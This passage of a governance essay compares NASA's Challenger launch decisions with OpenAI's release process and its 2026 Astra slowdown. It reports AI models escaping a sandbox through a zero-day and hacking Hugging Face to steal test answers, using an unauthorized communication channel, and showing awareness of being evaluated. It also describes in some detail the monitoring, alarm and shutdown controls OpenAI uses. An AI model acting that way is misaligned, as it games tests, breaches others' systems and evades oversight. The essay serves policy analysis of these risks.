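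Separate funding has not ended the pressure to fly. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule suffered thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the space station. Aerospace America reported that NASA's investigators found the wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. Jared Isaacman, NASA's current administrator, said that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). But NASA eventually decided that Starliner was unsafe for the return trip, so the capsule came back empty and the astronauts returned months later on another spacecraft.

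### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA's engineers disagreed about whether 53°F was the right physical limit, but a laboratory could measure how quickly a cold O-ring springs back, and Boisjoly had been trying to get that data since October. AI developers have no comparable agreement on how much deception or cyber skill makes a model unsafe. That would make it hard for a safety team to apply the nuclear-plant rigour that David Robinson, who has worked at OpenAI, has called for.

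NASA is also a public agency. After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission questioned managers about a single evening's telephone calls and published their answers. A private AI company can usually decide how much of an internal dispute to disclose, and its executives may profit from the launch. It also has no equivalent of the rule that astronauts must agree to the risk, since most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no say in its release.

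NASA was not racing a competitor when it launched Challenger or Discovery. It had cancelled Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next day. Even with no rival launch to worry about, Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' advice in half an hour. An AI company that delays a model by a month may lose customers to a rival, which gives its managers another reason to overrule the safety team.

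## OpenAI: who decides on a release and where safety staff report

At OpenAI, experts advise on a launch and the chief executive decides, much as Michael Griffin did at NASA in 2006. The rules are in the second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025. It covers only risks of "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks these risks in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can speed up AI research.

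### From test results to a decision

Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has reached either of two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase an existing risk, for instance by giving a novice real help with making a known biological weapon. OpenAI can release such a model only with adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new kind of danger, and it needs safeguards even during development. The group can also weigh evidence other than test scores, so its decision is partly a judgement.

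For a model that reaches a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That may spare engineers pointless work, but it also means the SAG has already made some allowance for the schedule before its advice reaches the person who has to weigh safety against the schedule.

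The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides on a release. The decision-maker can reject the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation, can accept the remaining risk and approve the launch, or can decide without the SAG taking part. The Preparedness Framework states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice. The SAG is therefore advisory, although it runs a check that looks like a launch gate.

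The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the SAG's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The SAG likewise recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides on them. A chief executive who disliked a threshold could therefore change it instead of overruling the group. OpenAI may also loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and conclude that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

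OpenAI has promised to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, except where the details are highly sensitive. It has also promised to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases. But the chief executive does not have to respond in writing when rejecting a recommendation, whereas a NASA manager must when overruling a formal dissent. The framework also does not name the SAG's members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out when version 2 appeared.

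No later version had replaced these rules by September 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* cites the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. In its announcement of the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

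OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its upcoming model Astra had shown signs of critical cyber capability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the work was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

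### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gives people outside management a say in OpenAI's releases. When OpenAI set it up in 2024, its members included chief executive Sam Altman and five senior employees, among them head of security Matt Knight, according to Obsolete. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions that he had the right to make. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee. It also said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

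The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, has reviewed each concession.

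Under these agreements, the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair cannot sit on the corporation's board but can observe that board's meetings. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release. When the corporation's directors decide a safety or security matter, they must consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

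The SSC now formally has a veto. Under the Preparedness Framework, which predates the agreements, the committee can review decisions, but only the full board can reverse them. OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right or explained what it counts as a safety or security matter. The duty to consider only the mission applies to directors, which includes Altman but not necessarily a delegate who approves a launch for him.

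On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about how the committee had used its power. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. Many other times, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also held up the model. Kolter said that the company had not pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, report that he testified to formal delays.

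This is better evidence than most companies offer, because Kolter testified under oath that the committee had used its power. The requests for data also matter, since even a poorly informed person with a veto can demand evidence. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or what changed as a result. A week's delay to finish paperwork and a three-month delay to rebuild a safeguard would both count as delays. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee's requests have been easy to grant.

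The committee may also have to rely on the company to tell it about problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the corporation "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so the remark may mean less than the critics think.

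Its independence from the corporation's board depends largely on Kolter, who in September 2026 was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the Foundation. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

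It is also unclear whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. In a letter released on 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman when the company had informed the committee. He also asked for a list of any committee recommendations that OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out, which would show how much real authority the committee has. A similar list for the SAG would be at least as useful, since that group reviews every launch the framework covers.

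### Where safety staff have reported since 2024

The SAG and the SSC both rely on what safety staff find, and OpenAI has moved those staff several times. In 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of its computing power to it over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, according to NBC DFW. Later that year it also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, left in October.

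Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the Superalignment team's research, according to Lopatto and Field. That answers the complaint that OpenAI dropped the work, but once the team was gone, no manager had the job of defending its budget or asking for the rest of the 20%.

The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, has also had an unsettled history. Its head stepped down in April 2025, and OpenAI advertised for a new one that December. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the job as leading the technical work behind the framework. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

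In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Wired broke the story. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

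A dispute followed in August over whether the Preparedness team still existed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report, including the company's explanation that it was streamlining before a stock market listing. No one appeared to have lost their job.

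A day later OpenAI told Constantin that it had not disbanded the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's statement to Constantin mentioned no head of preparedness between the research leaders and Jain, although its *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed that post only three months earlier among those who could propose changes. If nobody below Jain now covers all three areas, who looks at risks that combine them matters more than what the team is called.

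Some of the risks combine. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also work for long periods without supervision might get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other danger. A cyber specialist might rate such a model as manageable because the monitoring is good, while a colleague working on biology relies on the same monitoring without knowing that the model can evade it. Jain or the SAG could catch the contradiction, but both have many other things to read.

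### Safety staff inside the research organization

Putting safety staff under a research leader can give them influence while a model is still easy to change. Alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, need model snapshots, computing time and a say in which tasks a model trains on. A research leader can grant these, while a separate safety chief would have to negotiate for them.

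OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows that the teams may have to work closely together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new alarm system for training and testing. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to stop-work authority, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Staff will probably decide faster and better if they know each other's systems.

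The drawback is that one vice president now sets priorities both for people who want to train a model further and for people who may think it unsafe. If Glaese settles a disagreement between them, it may never reach the SAG or be recorded in writing. NASA's safety offices were in a similar position before the Challenger disaster. This arrangement matters even if testers don't fear punishment, because the person who reviews their work also needs the model to be ready.

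The trade-offs of placing safety staff inside research vary by group. At the trial, Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in groups that included safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy. Alignment researchers benefit most from being inside research, since their job is to improve the model. The arrangement suits preparedness testers least, because they judge their colleagues' work and their reports determine how many safeguards a model needs before release. A company could leave alignment in research and have the testers report to someone who is not responsible for releasing models.

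The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle the argument. OpenAI's agents began communicating through an unauthorized channel in May, so the July merger cannot have caused that failure. The incident also doesn't show that an independent safety team would have missed the same signs, because OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead once before.

### Testing time and launch pressure

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that safety testers now had days to examine a model instead of months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Heidecke said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

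The second version of the framework came out that month and is consistent with both the complaint and the reply. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It made automated tests the standard check. Slower "deep dives", such as expert attacks and laboratory studies, are used to validate those tests or to provide more evidence when the SAG asks for it. OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, saying continuous testing would replace them.

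A company can shorten its test period without losing anything if software can repeat in an afternoon what took a person a month. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of, and a short deadline can narrow the search further, as Anthropic found with its 24-hour check on Mythos Preview. Counting the serious problems OpenAI discovers after a release that a longer test could have caught would measure the testing better than counting days.

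David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, after three and a half years at the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He wanted layers of backup like those that protect nuclear plants and busy airports from human error. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

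Robinson's account draws on many launches, which makes it more useful than a complaint about a single model. He blamed the culture more than any missing rule. If he is right, a veto might help less than its supporters expect, because people who are always preparing for the next launch may not have time to find the evidence that would justify using it. But the same article reports that OpenAI had recently cancelled a model over safety problems found in testing, so pressure to launch does not always override safety concerns.

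### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

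The researchers replied with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

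OpenAI said on 9 October that the dismissals followed an investigation, concerned a "breach of trust" and had nothing to do with speaking out about safety. It did not say what the three had shared.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing that. OpenAI has good reasons to withhold some information, even from trusted evaluators. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a future model that reads them, get around it. An employee can also break a reasonable rule with good motives, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

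The dismissals could affect other staff whatever the motive. The framework lets any employee raise concerns about a violation, and it provides for outside experts to test models and safeguards, which requires staff to talk to them. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. If colleagues don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal, the cautious ones may tell evaluators less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing an anonymized example of what staff may and may not share with an outside investigator.

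### Whether a veto would help

Giving the SAG a veto would constrain the chief executive when commercial pressure is greatest, much as Microsoft's bug bar was meant to constrain product teams. To ship over a veto, the chief executive would have to appeal to the board or rewrite the rules, and either would be harder to hide than ignoring the SAG's advice.

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, as a witness, according to Piedmont Exedra. Campbell told the jury that a model had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, the panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft. The model had not posed a huge risk, she said, but the company needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low.

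There are also reasons to leave the decision with the chief executive. The SAG assesses severe risks, but somebody has to weigh them against a model's benefits, such as helping defenders find flaws before attackers do. SAG members with a veto might block too many releases, since they would share the blame for a disaster but not the losses from a needless delay.

People who think the SAG should be able to stop a launch also have to consider who would sit on it. While the group only advises, the chief executive has little to lose from a cautious member, who might notice something useful and whose inconvenient objections he can reject. If the group could block a release, each cautious member could cause a delay, and the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue, chooses the members.

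A simple calculation shows when this would cancel the benefit. Suppose the present group objects to a share *c* of dangerous launches, and the chief executive heeds a share *h* of those objections. Advice then stops *c* × *h* of the dangerous launches. If the group that the chief executive would appoint under a veto objects to a share *v*, the veto stops *v* of them, so it does better only if

*v* > *c* × *h*.

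In an invented example, a group that objects to 80% of dangerous launches and persuades the chief executive half the time stops 40% of them. A veto would stop more if the new members objected to 60%, but fewer if they objected to only 30%. If the chief executive already heeded 95% of the original group's objections, the group would stop 76% of dangerous launches without a veto. The new members would have to object to more than 76% for a veto to help, so it would add little and could easily do harm.

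The veto could add far more under a chief executive who heeds only 20% of objections, because the new members would need to object to just over 16% of dangerous launches. But that chief executive also has the strongest reason to appoint people who never object. The calculation leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out dangerous plans that staff drop because they expect a veto, and counting those would favour the veto.

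OpenAI's present rules would make it easy to weaken a veto through appointments. Terms last a year, so a member who blocked a launch in March could be gone by the following spring. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so replacing the chair might be enough. People outside OpenAI might not notice, because the framework doesn't name the members.

The Foundation's committee could appoint the SAG's members instead, give them longer terms, and require a written reason to remove one. OpenAI could also publish their names, so that outsiders would see if product executives replaced specialists in biology or security. However, the committee's part-time directors would probably rely on management to suggest candidates, which would bring back some of the original problem.

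A smaller change would be to refer disagreements to the committee automatically. Whenever the chief executive rejected a SAG recommendation, both sides would send the committee their reasons in writing. The release would wait for the committee's answer, with a limit of perhaps five working days so that the referral could not delay it indefinitely. Because the SAG could not block a release by itself, the chief executive would have less reason to fill it with like-minded people. The committee would also no longer rely on chance to learn of disputes. It would need a few technical staff of its own, with access to the test logs, to check which side's account was right before the deadline.

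## OpenAI's Astra: a model slowed in August 2026 and released in September

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the strictest part of its Preparedness Framework for the first time. It slowed work on its unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, and it released the model two days later. Almost all public information about these weeks comes from OpenAI's own posts, which describe the safeguards in detail but hardly mention who decided what.

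### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The first pause followed an intrusion by two other models. In the week of 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models reached the internet through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

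OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, so it did not monitor some other runs in which models used tools.

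A launch gate could not have prevented this failure, because the harm happened during a test. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it applied to customers at the time would have stopped the intrusion. If that is right, its researchers were running the models with weaker safeguards than customers had.

### From the first pause to the release

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training.

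The Astra finding came next. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company reached that conclusion "last night", based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the later steps.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it was still holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Disclosed the intrusion | Work in which frontier models ran code or used online tools |
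| After the intrusion (no exact dates given) | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Training of its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Published an account of the pause | Many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | Some smaller experimental runs |
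| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical finding and judged the safeguards sufficient for release | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions, except for selected testers |

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the finding, but the length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI never published its original planned release date. It said only that it had delayed "parts of" Astra's development and release. The larger training runs that OpenAI held back beyond the two-week pause were for future versions of Astra, so part of the slowdown affected those versions instead of the one customers received.

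OpenAI also gave ordinary users a restricted version of Astra that refuses much offensive cyber work, while vetted defenders could apply for a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits without access to the programme and 92% with it. The restriction therefore withholds a great deal of this capability from ordinary users, as long as OpenAI vets applicants well and users can't bypass the refusals.

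### What the Critical rule required

The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. Such a model also needs safeguards during development.

On 7 August, OpenAI listed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, encrypted model weights and limits on network access, and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the controls, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

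The wording allows this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" its standards, meaning decided what they are. The company had been drafting stronger requirements since the intrusion. A reader could argue that the halt ended once those requirements existed, and that any work with adequate safeguards could then continue. But on this reading, a complete halt would have lasted a day at most, because OpenAI announced the finding and the controls in the same post, a day after reaching its conclusion.

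A stricter reader would object that nobody can call a standard adequate before testing it, and OpenAI seemed to share some of that doubt. On 18 August it was still gathering evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, and it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Ten days later it restarted the large run, saying the new requirements were in place.

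It is also unclear whether the rule strictly applied before September, because until then OpenAI had been unable to rule out the capability but had not confirmed it. OpenAI was cautious and acted anyway. Waiting for confirmation could have left Astra in less secure conditions for another 25 days. The confirmation did not stop any work, because by then OpenAI had already restarted the large run and considered the safeguards good enough for release.

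### Whether the rule worked

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had halted parts of development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

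OpenAI also chose the higher rating, Critical, when the evidence left some room for argument. Its own experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system and told it to break into both, without suggesting how. Astra broke into a browser build in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which a company could have used to argue against a Critical rating.

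Critics who say OpenAI acted late point to the July intrusion. Several safety experts told Fortune at the time that the models involved already appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. Under the framework, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The two models escaped a locked-down environment and broke into another company to pass a test, which comes close to the second description, though a single intrusion does not show that they could do the same to a well-defended target.

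OpenAI maintained that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the threshold, at "High", and its later tests support that. In tests on 22 programs inspired by the company's internal systems, Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. But OpenAI's August posts don't include a rating for the other model involved in the intrusion, which was more capable than Sol. If that model was Critical, the rule should have applied to it weeks before anyone applied it to Astra.

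Others may think OpenAI released Astra too quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had limited time with Astra before the release and could not finish testing how well outsiders can monitor the model when it works as an agent. The unfinished tests matter because OpenAI relies on monitoring as a safeguard, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

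OpenAI answered that it relies mainly on alignment, with monitoring as a second layer, and that Astra is better aligned. The company built decoy targets, called honeypots, into a simulation of the test that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Without the safeguards used in public products, Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

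These results are encouraging, but some of the improvement could come from Astra recognizing tests. In a set of simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded on these limitations in the system card, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

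On this evidence, the rule made OpenAI improve its safeguards but did not stop development. Its effect depended on the company's own judgement of which controls were adequate and when the work met them.

### Who decided

The release seems to have followed OpenAI's usual process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. According to the system card, an internal Safeguards Report "informed" both the group's recommendation and the decision by "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card does not name the leaders, give the group's recommendation or state whether they followed it.

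The card's Preparedness section does not mention the board or its Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to oversee these decisions. The committee may still have reviewed Astra, but Zico Kolter's testimony that it had twice formally requested a delay cannot refer to this case, because he testified in May, before Astra was slowed.

Even less is known about the pause and the restart. OpenAI's posts attribute both to "we". If the Safety Advisory Group asked for the pause and the chief executive agreed despite objections from research, the group has more real authority than its advisory role suggests. But if research leaders chose to pause because their own test environments had failed, the episode tells us little about the group's influence. It is also unclear who decided that the new requirements were in place for the restart on 28 August. NASA's flight readiness certificates are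 signed, and O'Connor and Scolese could write their objections next to their signatures. OpenAI could publish a short record of who approved the restart and whether anyone objected without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious work, published on 18 August, depends on automated monitoring. Classifiers check a model's internal activity with every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity.

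OpenAI gives the highest priority to alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt is therefore enough to cause a pause, whereas the doubts raised on the night before the Challenger launch did not stop it.

The rule is narrower than the stop-work authority at the Hanford nuclear site, where employees can act on their own judgement. OpenAI's procedure starts with an automated alert, so it does not cover behaviour that the system misses. Unlike Hanford's rules, OpenAI's post also does not specify who must agree before paused work resumes. If research leaders can restart it alone, the safety team may only be able to delay the work.

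False alarms will make the rule harder to maintain. Suppose the system raises 20 top-priority alarms a month during a training run. Staff clear 18 in time, and each of the other two stops the run for a day. The run loses two days in 30, about 7% of its time, even if every alarm was false. Researchers would have good reason to ask for a less sensitive system, and whoever sets its sensitivity would have much of the power that the rule gives to the three teams.

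The monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers, with large differences between types of work. The percentage increase in OpenAI's total computing is smaller, because the company monitors only some of it. Managers will still notice the extra demand whenever chips are scarce.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Since 7 August the requirement has also covered every other internal use of Astra with tools. The new rules depend less on correctly predicting which run will be dangerous, which OpenAI failed to do before the intrusion.

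### Tests before internal use, and a way to stop everything

OpenAI now also requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely as coding agents, and the models begin with a period of restricted use. This resembles Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, but restricted use may reveal behaviour that a short round of tests misses. The system card calls the tests "blocking", but its account of internal deployment does not give a pass mark or identify who can waive a failure. By November, OpenAI was presenting alignment tests and close monitoring as its general approach to internal deployment.

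The company announced a faster way to stop models that month. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research workload that runs a model. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too.

The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to intervene. If OpenAI barely meets its target for raising an alert and staff use their full half hour, a model could keep working for an hour after the system detects a problem. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to break into an operating system, so an hour might be soon enough to interrupt a similar attack, but it would be too late to stop a model from copying a file. Staff can act sooner if they are sure, and their willingness to do so probably matters more than making Control Room a few seconds faster.

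### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, publication and the scope of their work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement at OpenAI, the longer of two whose length is public. Six Apollo staff will study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors during training, evaluations and internal deployment. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses access to an important log, for instance, Apollo could tell readers that its conclusions rest on incomplete evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment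 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement to check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Many safety researchers consider the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had said he would give outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the pledge to 12 September. He praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the voluntary programme, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible.

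Giving assessors full employee access could expose details of monitoring systems, so some limits are reasonable. The assessors also need employees to speak openly to them, and the October dismissals may have made employees less willing to do so. The programme's rules cover these discussions and could help if they make clear what staff may share. The assessors will probably have most of their influence through what they publish, but a report published after a launch can affect only later launches.

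### What moved the company

OpenAI gave more than one explanation for its decisions. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the intrusion had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the intrusion it had paused training to strengthen its training infrastructure.

The order of events suggests that the first restrictions came more from the intrusion than from the rule. OpenAI stopped frontier models from using online tools immediately after the intrusion, but the test results that raised concern about Astra came only in the days before 7 August. The two-week training pause may also have begun before those results, although OpenAI has not published the dates of the pause.

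The Critical rule better explains the measures that applied only to Astra, including monitoring whenever the model used tools and the hold on work that did not meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. The intrusion probably made the rule easier to follow, since OpenAI was already rebuilding its test environments and could announce new controls within a day of the finding.

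Government pressure was growing, but there is no sign that any government asked for the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to let government agencies test Astra. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office on 10 August, describes US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A company that expects new laws has a reason to show it can restrain itself. Senator Blumenthal's questions about the intrusion became public only after the release.

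Staff may also have pushed for the pause in private. The best-known public complaints, David Robinson's resignation essay and the letter from the three dismissed researchers, came in October, too late to have influenced it. The planned stock market listing could have encouraged or discouraged the pause, because investors would dislike both a second intrusion and a long delay to OpenAI's most capable model. The Critical rule would be tested more clearly if OpenAI made such a finding with no recent intrusion to justify slowing down.

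## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and decisions to delay

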